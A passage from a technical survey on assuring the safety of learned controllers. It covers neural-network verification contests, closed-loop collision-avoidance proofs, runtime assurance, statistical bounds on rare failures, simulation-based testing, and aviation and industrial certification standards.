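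The learned safety certificates resemble barrier functions. Their checks cover the whole range of states and include the system's motion, so they come closest to proving that a controller is safe. Six of the twelve passed and six failed. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, because difficulty also depends heavily on how many inputs the proof must cover. Some of the VGG16 checks, for example, let only a single pixel vary. The organisers selected 60 checks from six image classifiers, deliberately including many hard ones, and the best tool settled 63% of them.

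Most proofs about neural networks that process images show that small changes to a given image do not alter the network's answer. A car that steers by camera needs a different guarantee, that it notices every pedestrian. Nobody can formally define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so a verification tool cannot check this property.

Verification tools can be wrong. In the 2026 contest, the tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the tools in second and third place gave none. One of those two, Vibecheck, was written largely by Claude, an AI model, in two months under researchers' direction. The 2025 contest included a set of 50 checks in which every property was false by design. One tool reported proofs for 18 of them, and another for 12 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International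 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

Rounding causes subtler problems. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another. The 2026 contest included 50 checks on an adaptive cruise control system. One tool reported 34 proofs and two others each reported 17 violations, so at least one check must have been reported as both proved and violated. The organisers penalised nobody, presumably because the violation was small enough to be a rounding error. They eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

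### From single pieces of advice to collisions

Each of the 186 ACAS Xu checks covers one piece of advice at one moment. In flight, an aircraft receives new advice every second, and each turn it makes changes the next input. The aircraft could therefore still collide even if all ten properties held, so a proof of safety has to cover the closed loop, in which advice changes the aircraft's motion and that motion changes the next advice.

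*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) used reachable sets to prove closed-loop safety for two simplified systems modelled on early ACAS designs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to do the same for the 45 networks across the full range of speeds. They made the task as easy as they could by assuming that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows all advice instantly. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet (150 m) of each other horizontally at the same altitude.

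Their method works backwards from collisions. They divided all possible collisions into about 1.3 million groups and calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, two seconds earlier, and so on. At each step they kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the collision. If a chain of these positions reaches back beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet (18.5 km), the system has failed to prevent a collision it had time to avoid. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. They then replayed each failure without rounding to check whether it still happened.

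The method usually found a real collision within a minute. In one collision, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. Designers often judge such systems by how many near-collisions they prevent across many simulated encounters, but a system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

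Bak and Tran proved that the version with rounded inputs is safe when the aircraft using it flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, roughly the speed of sound. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It does not apply to the original system, in which they found a collision at 964 feet per second.

They also ran random simulations of the same system, in batches of 1.5 million. A batch contained about 17 collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but when they were converging vertically, it took about 14 batches to find one. In 150 million runs of the converging case, no collision occurred with the own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, although the backward method had found one at 964. A tester who relied only on random runs would have concluded that only slow aircraft were at risk.

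### Guarding a controller that nobody has proved safe

Engineers can also build protection around a learned controller instead of proving that the controller itself is safe. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the system while it operates and switches control to a simple, verified backup when the system gets too close to a limit. For a car, the backup might be full braking.

The monitor has to hand control to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Suppose the car from the barrier example is doing 24 m/s, the monitor checks it every tenth of a second, and the learned controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². In the worst case, the car would use up about 3.6 m of the spare distance $h$ between checks. At that speed, the monitor must therefore hand over whenever $h$ is below 3.6 m. If $h$ is larger, the learned controller may do anything until the next check, because full braking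 will still stop the car in time.

With this arrangement, engineers have to prove that the monitor measures the state correctly, that it switches in time, and that the backup works from every state in which it might take over. They don't have to prove anything about the learned controller. For braking in a straight line, this is far easier than analysing a neural network. But the monitor still depends on sensors. If the driverless taxi that ignored the back half of an articulated bus had had a monitor using the same tracking software, the monitor would also have calculated the spare distance to the wrong part of the bus. Some systems also have no simple safe action. An aircraft, for example, has to keep flying and can't stop as a car can.

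Frequent handovers to the backup can make a system useless, or harmful in other ways, as when stationary taxis blocked fire crews. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) points out that plain switching has no principled way to balance safety against performance. An evaluator should therefore report how often the backup takes over and how well the system performs with the monitor running.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to simplified ACAS systems, but worked out the overrides in advance. They compared a neural network with the original table at every entry and stored the correct advice wherever the two differed. In flight, the system checks this store first and uses the network only if it finds nothing. The best networks matched at least 97% of the table, so the store stayed small. For horizontal manoeuvres,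 the whole system took up almost a thousandth of the original space.

The combined system matches the table at every grid point, but the comparison does not cover the states between them. An earlier version used verification tools to cover continuous regions, but only for one pair of speeds. Matching the table guarantees safety only if the table itself is safe, and showing that requires a closed-loop proof.

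### Proofs or probabilities

In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue that worst-case proofs are the wrong goal for complex machines such as driverless cars and household robots. The computation these proofs require can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and covering every rare case tends to make the machine too cautious, as when a car must always allow for ice on the road. They know of no driverless car that has been proved free of crashes in real traffic. They propose proving instead that the probability of failure is below a fixed threshold, and lowering that threshold over time.

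Jang and colleagues raise the related objection that the value of a barrier function does not correspond to any probability of staying safe. If disturbances follow a bell curve, they have no upper limit, and almost any system will eventually fail. Jang and colleagues therefore estimate how fast the probability of staying safe shrinks. In the long run, it is multiplied by a constant factor $\gamma$ at each step. At ten steps a second, a $\gamma$ of 0.999999 reduces the probability by about 3.5% for each hour of operation. Their method learns $\gamma$ from data, so it gives an estimate rather than a proof.

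The main reply to the case for probabilities is that a probability of failure requires a trusted distribution of conditions. He and colleagues' own theorem makes this clear. To prove that the failure rate is below a threshold $\theta$, they require

$$\hat r+E_{\text{sampling}}+E_{\text{system}}+E_{\text{environment}}<\theta$$

where $\hat r$ is the failure rate in simulation. The other terms are the largest errors that could come from the limited number of runs, from differences between the simulated and the real machine, and from differences between simulated and real surroundings.

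Suppose the threshold is one crash per million trips, the simulated rate is 0.2 per million, and the sampling and system errors are at most 0.1 each. That leaves 0.6 per million for the environment error. If one real trip in a million involves a situation that never occurs in the simulation, and the car always crashes in that situation, the environment error is 1 per million and the proof fails. Developers can only account for such situations if they know about them, and they are least likely to know about the ones their simulator lacks. He and colleagues acknowledge that the environment error is hard to calculate, and suggest better simulators and statistical estimates of the mismatch.

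The same difficulty affects methods that calculate probabilities for the network itself. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network breaks a property. These bounds are more informative than a statement that the property fails, but they depend on the assumed distribution of encounters, so the probability changes if traffic patterns change. A worst-case proof holds regardless of how often each situation occurs, as long as the situations stay within its limits.

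But those limits need evidence too. A designer who assumes that the brakes can always deliver 4 m/s² is also making a claim about the world, and some roads will prove it wrong. The two approaches can work together here, and He and colleagues themselves propose proving safety outright where possible and using statistics for the rest. If a proof covers every condition in a set $S$, then

$$P(\text{failure})\ \le\ P(\text{conditions outside } S)$$

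The developer no longer needs to know how common each situation within $S$ is, only how often the system leaves $S$. For the braking car, the developer needs to estimate how often the road is too slippery to brake at 4 m/s². If that happens on one trip in 10,000, the proof guarantees no more than one crash per 10,000 trips. Showing that crashes are rarer than that requires evidence about what the car does on slippery roads.

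## How much testing a claim of rare failure needs

A developer can measure how often a car crashes on slippery roads by driving it on them and counting the crashes. Even a test with no crashes gives an upper limit on the crash rate, because a long test without one would be unlikely if crashes were common.

### The zero-failure bound

Assume that every trial has the same probability of failure $p$ and that the trials are independent. The chance that $n$ trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below $p$, a tester needs enough clean trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

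$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works for small $p$, because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$.

| Claim | Clean record needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 0.3% of episodes fail | 1,000 episodes |
| Less than one death per 92 million miles (the US rate in 2013) | 275 million miles |
| Less than one failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

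The 95% means that a controller with a failure probability of $p$ or more would produce such a record in at most 1 in 20 tests. It does not mean that this particular controller has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on what the tester knew about the controller beforehand.

A perfect score on a benchmark of 1,000 episodes is therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost three per 1,000, which would mean almost 30 failures a day in a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day. The test can also reject good controllers. A controller that fails half as often as the claim allows has only a 22% chance of completing the test without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance.

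If the tester fixes the length of the test in advance, one failure raises the requirement to about $4.7/p$ trials and two failures raise it to about $6.3/p$. But if the tester plans for $3/p$ trials and extends the test to $4.7/p$ after a single failure, a controller with a failure probability of exactly $p$ passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a result by Littlewood and Wright that, after a fault is repaired, it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing than to restart the count from zero.

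The number of independent trials can be much smaller than the number of runs. If 1,000 episodes start from the same ten layouts and the controller does the same thing each time, the tester has only ten trials, which support only a claim that the failure rate is below 26%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that runs can be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that assuming independence can make a claim too optimistic. It recommends repeating the calculation with a slightly more general model that allows for dependence, to check whether the claim still holds.

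### Three questions about road deaths

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. They calculated how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, to estimate the rate, and to show that it is lower than the human rate. To convert miles into years, they assumed 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

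| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate a rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Estimate a rate like the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show that the rate is 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

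Estimating takes longer than demonstrating because the tester has to see enough deaths to count. For a relative precision of $\delta$, the number is

$$x=\left(\frac{1.96}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that the cars have a lower death rate than human drivers takes longer because the difference between the two rates is only a fifth of the human rate. Driving 11 billion miles gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference if it is real, and driving 5 billion miles gives a 50% chance. If the cars were only 5% better, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles.

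Even these figures are optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treated the death rate for human drivers as a known constant. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so the benchmark could be out of date by the time a slow test ends.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish a car's death rate by test-driving it before sale. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time of their study, and its successor, Waymo, has since driven many times as far. Americans together drive nearly three trillion miles a year, or 275 million in about 50 minutes, so a widely used system would soon produce the evidence. But the public would already have taken the risk by then, so they recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

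### One failure in a billion hours

For flight software, even testing a very large fleet is not enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once every ten billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take 1.1 million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000 units.

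Extrapolating from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs does not avoid the need for very long tests. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure probability per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing, because it would cause failures so rarely.

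Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the software and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, that is one system failure in roughly 90 million hours. But different programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program, joint failures were much more common than independence would predict. If failures aren't independent, the example system could fail as often as about once in 185 hours. Evaluators would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing any other system with an equally strict target.

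Butler and Finelli found one theoretical exception. If a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes just 16 days because testers can skip the idle time between inputs. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, which leaves no idle time to skip.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what a clean record says about the future if the assessor starts with no information about the failure rate $\lambda$. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

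$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\;t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

So a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, it must already have run for a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from good engineering practice and from models of a system's structure. They judged that combining this evidence with test results raises the reliability a developer can demonstrate, but not by enough to meet targets like this one.

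Neither paper implies that flight software misses its target. Their claim is that testing cannot show whether it does.

### What prior evidence can add

For less extreme targets, prior evidence such as simulation results, proofs about a backup system or the record of similar products can make a practical difference. Bayesian statistics uses this evidence to give each possible failure rate a starting probability, then updates these probabilities as test results arrive. When a test has no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and an assessor can rarely justify a complete set of them.

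Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two beliefs from the assessor, and finds the least favourable starting probabilities consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to Kalra and Paddock's example. The assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the car meets an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, a death rate 100 times lower than the human drivers' rate $p$, and tests the claim that the car's rate is no higher than $p$.

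In the least favourable case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses it has a death rate just above $p$. A much worse car would probably have had a fatal crash during the test, so the clean record makes it less likely. After $n$ clean miles, the confidence in the claim is at least

$$C=\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}+(1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

Setting $C$ to 95% and solving for $n$ gives

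$$n=\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{19\,(1-\theta)}{\theta}\right)$$

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 69 million failure-free miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, while one who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million.

Most of the confidence comes from the prior belief. The 69 million miles only raise it from 90% to 95%, and an assessor who began at 95% would need no miles at all. Before the car has driven on public roads, someone has to justify being 90% sure that it is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple backup system could support such a belief, because engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal without further beliefs, however many clean miles the car drives.

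A farm vehicle that must fail less than once in 1,000 miles needs less testing. If the assessor is already 90% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 miles, about 830 miles without a failure are enough, compared with 3,000 under the zero-failure bound.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that incomplete failure records can lead an assessor to make a dangerously optimistic claim, even if the assessor tries to interpret them cautiously. They studied a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard, but some logs record only that it failed.

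### Why an update weakens the old record

Developers change their software often, and a record without failures is direct evidence only about the version that was tested. Zhao and colleagues extended their example to a car whose old version had driven 69 million miles without a death. The number of miles the new version must drive depends on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one.

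| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80% confidence, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did. A long clean record does nothing to rule out the least favourable explanation, which is that the old version was nearly perfect and the update made it worse. The assessor could discard the old record and start again, requiring 69 million miles, but only if they were 90% confident in the new version on its own merits.

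That confidence may be harder to justify for a learned controller. An engineer who corrects one equation in a classical controller can often show which situations the correction affects, but retraining a neural network can change its response to any input.

A change of surroundings raises the same problem. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. In their example, an assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, and also has some direct confidence in the car's summer performance. For this assessor, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones.

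### Trial counts in robot learning

Researchers who train robot arms work with far smaller numbers. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, put the usual size of an evaluation at 10 to 60 trials. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) describes a benchmark of seven controllers on 12 tasks that aimed for 30 trials of each controller on each task. Even if every trial succeeded, the zero-failure bound would leave room for a high failure rate:

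| Clean trials | Failure probability is below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

These tests are mostly meant to compare controllers, and many are too small even for that. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per controller. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark with ten episodes per task, gives a margin of error of about 19 percentage points for a success rate near 90%. Adding that margin to 90% gives more than 100%, because the usual approximation is unreliable for small samples. An exact calculation for nine successes in ten gives a range from 55% to almost 100%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, quotes the Toyota Research Institute's warning of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

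Sequential tests reduce the number of trials by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Snyder and colleagues presented one at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference. The tester runs the old and new controllers in pairs of trials and scores each from 0 to 1. A running total of evidence $X$ starts at 1 and changes after each pair:

$$X_{n+1}=X_n\,\big(1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\big)$$

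Here $r$ is a controller's score, and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the program sets before each pair, using the earlier results. The new controller counts as better if $X$ reaches 20. If it is not better, $X$ does not grow on average, and the chance that $X$ ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, $X$ passes 20 after eight pairs in a row in which only the new controller succeeds, since $1.5^8$ is about 26.

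Snyder and colleagues applied the test to existing results from two controllers on long tasks, scored with partial credit for completed steps. The test used 598 of the original study's 2,000 simulated runs and 286 of its 500 real runs. *AnyRank* (2026) extends the approach from pairs of controllers to rankings.

Early stopping cannot shorten the testing needed to show that failures are rare in the same way. When a test of this kind is used to show that the failure rate is below $p$, each success can multiply the evidence by at most $1/(1-p)$. Reaching 20 therefore takes about $3/p$ trials without a failure, the same as the zero-failure bound. The test of Snyder and colleagues also compares average scores. If it compared controllers A and B from earlier by completed runs, it would rank B higher even though B is the one that crashes.

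### Fewer runs in simulation

Simulated crashes hurt nobody, and a computer can run many simulations at once. Plain sampling means drawing conditions at their natural frequency and counting the failures. The relative error of the resulting estimate, measured as one standard deviation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Estimating a failure probability with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If the probability is one in a million, that takes about 100 million runs. With one second of computing per run, 1,000 processors would finish in 28 hours, so plain sampling is feasible for a simple simulator. A simulator that generates camera images may need a minute per run, which would take the same processors 69 days. For a one-in-a-billion failure, both times would be 1,000 times longer.

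Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Let $f(x)$ be the natural probability density of conditions $x$, and $q(x)$ the density that the tester uses instead. If $I(x)$ is 1 when the controller fails and 0 otherwise, then

$$p=\int I(x)f(x)\,dx=\int I(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx\ \approx\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n I(x_i)\,w(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{f(x)}{q(x)}$$

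The weight $w$ is small for conditions that the tester has made more common than they are in real operation. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ is above zero wherever a failure can naturally occur.

For instance, a car might crash only when the vehicle ahead brakes hard just as the radar drops out. The two events are independent and each happens in one run in 1,000, so the crash probability is one in a million. The tester makes each event happen in half of the runs. A quarter of the runs now end in a crash, and the tester gives each crash a weight of $(0.001/0.5)^2$, or four in a million. Averaging the weights over all runs, with zero for runs without a crash, gives the correct probability of one in a million. About 300 runs are enough for a relative error of 10%.

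To choose $q$ well, the tester has to know roughly which conditions lead to failures. Suppose the same car also crashes in a rare kind of fog, five times in a million runs, and the tester has left fog at its natural frequency. There is a 99.85% chance that 300 runs contain no fog crash. The estimate then stays near one in a million, although the true rate is about six in a million, and its calculated error still looks small. If a fog crash does occur in a run with neither of the other events, that run has a weight of almost 4, and the estimate jumps to more than 1%. Searches for single failures, like those in the previous section, can help by showing which conditions to make more common.

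Splitting methods keep the natural frequencies and instead copy promising runs. The tester defines a series of levels between normal driving and a crash, such as smaller and smaller gaps to the car ahead. Whenever a run reaches the next level, the program saves its state and starts several new runs from there, each with fresh random disturbances. The failure probability is the product of the chances of passing from each level to the next:

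$$p=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_k$$

With six levels and a one-in-ten chance at each, $p$ is one in a million. In the ideal case, where all the states saved at a level are equally dangerous, 5,400 runs per level give a relative error of 10%, for a total of 32,400 partial runs instead of 100 million full ones. Splitting needs failures that develop gradually. If a car ignores an obstacle it has never detected, the gap may look normal until shortly before the crash, and the levels then do little to identify the runs likely to end in one.

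### Accelerated tests of automated vehicles

In a full traffic simulation, hundreds of small decisions by other drivers affect the outcome, so choosing $q$ by hand is impractical. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to make these choices. The simulated drivers mostly behaved normally but attempted dangerous manoeuvres at selected moments, and the researchers used weights to correct the resulting crash rate. Because crashes are rare, they trained only on safety-critical moments. They also drove a real automated car on test tracks while feeding it simulated traffic. They reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic.

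That speed-up reduces the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate in a given model of traffic, and much of the later discussion has been about whether to trust the model. For example, the theorem by He and colleagues allows for simulator error. Salako and Muhammad note that accelerated methods typically depend on validated simulation models, and they cite calls for firmer rules on when to stop testing and how to justify claims about a simulator's accuracy.

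### What the simulator gets wrong

More runs reduce the sampling error, but they don't correct errors in the simulator. In the braking example, the tester assumed that radar dropouts were unrelated to hard braking. If spray from a braking truck makes the radar drop out in 1 in 100 hard stops instead of 1 in 1,000, the true crash probability is ten in a million. The simulation would still estimate one in a million, with a 10% margin of error.

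A simulator can make the estimated failure rate too high or too low. Crude tyre physics might produce crashes that would not happen on a real road, but developers usually discover such errors when they investigate the crashes. A failure that the simulator cannot produce always makes the estimate too low, and developers are less likely to notice the error because there is no simulated crash to investigate.

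One remedy is to run the same $m$ scenarios in simulation and in reality and correct the simulated rate by the average difference:

$$\hat p_{\text{real}}=\hat p_{\text{sim}}+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\big(I_{\text{real},i}-I_{\text{sim},i}\big)$$

Snyder and colleagues cite recent statistically rigorous methods that combine small hardware tests with large simulations. These methods work well for a robot that fails on a fifth of its attempts, because a few hundred matched trials contain many failures. They help much less when failures are rare. If 1,000 matched trials contain no failures on hardware or in simulation, the correction to the simulated failure rate is zero, but the zero-failure bound still allows a real failure rate of up to 0.3%.

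The same bound applies to failures that the simulator cannot produce. To show that these failures together occur less than once in a million trips, the developer needs about three million real trips without one. Simulation can replace most of the testing for known kinds of failure, but simulation alone cannot show that the list of known kinds is complete.

### Near-misses in place of accidents

Real driving contains many more near-misses than accidents. A common measure is the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car 20 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s has two seconds. An evaluator can count how often this time falls below a threshold and use the relation

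$$\text{accident rate}=\text{near-miss rate}\times P(\text{accident}\mid\text{near-miss})$$

The first factor is easy to measure. The second usually comes from data on human drivers or from an extrapolation like the earlier one for extreme values, and that estimate may not hold for a new controller.

Human drivers in the US have about 174 reported crashes for every death, according to Kalra and Paddock's figures. If driverless cars had the same ratio, 1.6 million miles without a crash would support the same claim about deaths as 275 million miles without a death. But a driverless car might avoid most minor bumps and still occasionally hit something at full speed. If it crashed a third as often as human drivers, but each crash was three times as likely to kill, it would cause just as many deaths.

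An evaluator can avoid estimating the second factor by treating every warning event as an accident. Betschinske and colleagues describe an example from the automotive standard ISO 21448, which requires that an emergency braking system brake without cause no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If human drivers caused one such collision per 2 million km (an invented rate), the developer would need to test for 6 million km without a false braking. If only one false braking in 100 led to a collision, the system could brake falsely 100 times as often and cause the same number of collisions, so 60,000 km would be enough. To use the shorter test, the developer would need evidence that only one false braking in 100 leads to a collision.

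Interventions are harder to interpret. When a safety driver or an automatic monitor brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so a safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts reconstruct the missing outcome by simulating the car from the moment before the intervention, sometimes including the reactions of other road users. The result then depends on whether the simulator is accurate. Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety claims on a falling rate of driver takeovers. A developer could reduce that rate by choosing easier roads or telling safety drivers to wait longer.

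Near-misses are more dependable as a warning than as evidence of safety. If a fleet normally has 30 near-misses in 30,000 km and has 60 over the same distance after an update, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer can act before anyone is hurt. A drop from 30 to 15 is weaker evidence that the system has become safer, because the most dangerous failures may come without a near-miss.

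## Failure-rate targets and integrity levels in certification

Regulators approved aircraft, chemical plants and factory machines long before anyone trained a controller from data, and they also faced failures too rare to count in a test. In the procedure they adopted, engineers list the ways a function can fail, grade the harm each failure could do, limit how often it may happen, and divide that limit among the components. Suppliers can measure how often a single valve or circuit fails, and engineers can use those rates to calculate a failure rate for the whole system that is too low to observe directly.

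### Severity classes for airliners

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets the design rules for large aeroplanes in CS-25. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* includes rule 25.1309, on equipment and systems, and official guidance on how to meet it. The US rule has the same number. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how to meet it in its current advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced one from 1988.

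Both agencies grade failure conditions. A failure condition is the effect on the aircraft and the people in it, whatever combination of faults caused it.

| Class | Typical effect | Required rarity | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
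| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to fly reliably, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

Each limit is an average over the flying time of every aircraft of the type. But if a failure matters only during landing, the FAA applies the limit to each flight. Otherwise a manufacturer could make a high risk during one minute of landing look smaller by averaging it over ten hours of cruising.

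A low calculated failure rate is not enough for approval. No single failure must be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA also rejects a calculated rate of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure condition can occur.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems. They wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so all the systems together could cause at most one severe accident per ten million hours. They later divided this allowance equally among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions:

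$$10^{-6}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{100}=10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}$$

The last step was taken for convenience, because without it engineers could not judge whether one system was acceptable until they had analysed every system on the aircraft and added up the results. EASA acknowledges that the figure of 100 conditions was assumed "arbitrarily". If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, all at their limits, its systems alone would cause one severe accident per million hours, as many as all causes together in the original estimate.

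Suppose 1,000 airliners of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a total of 90 million hours. A failure condition at the limit has about a 9% chance of ever occurring in the fleet. This fits the official description of "extremely improbable" as something not expected in the life of a whole type. But 100 conditions at the limit would produce about nine catastrophes. The FAA states that its figures are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them since Concorde because aircraft designed this way, with the other rules in force, have been acceptably safe in service.

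### Integrity levels in industry

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, gives each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). The level sets how rarely the function may fail dangerously and how rigorously engineers must develop it. The second edition, from 2010, has these ranges:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or constant use | Probability of failure per demand, for rare use |
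|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The choice of column depends on the demand rate, which is how often the function has to act. A cruise controller works constantly, so a dangerous failure can do harm at once, and engineers use the hourly rate of dangerous failures. An emergency shutdown system at a chemical plant may sit idle for years, and its failure does harm only if the plant needs it before someone repairs it. For functions that face at most one demand a year, engineers use the probability of failure per demand.

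The two columns match at one demand a year. At that rate, a function that fails on one demand in 1,000 allows one accident in 1,000 years, or about 9 million hours, which is close to the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 in both columns.

Suppose the pressure in a reactor rises dangerously once in five years, and the plant's owner and regulator will tolerate an explosion once in 10,000 years. The protection may then fail on at most one demand in 2,000, so the plant needs a SIL 3 shutdown system. If the reactor also has a relief valve that works 99 times out of 100, the shutdown system may fail on one demand in 20, and SIL 1 is enough. The lower level is enough only if the valve and the shutdown system fail independently.

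Carmakers use ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018. For each possible failure, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how easily the driver could control the outcome. Together these ratings give a level from A to D, or no special level. For example, a cruise controller might brake hard on a motorway for no reason. If engineers give this failure the worst rating on all three scales, the function gets level D. If they instead judge that at least 99% of drivers could control the car, the level drops to B, and the target for random hardware failures loosens from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour.

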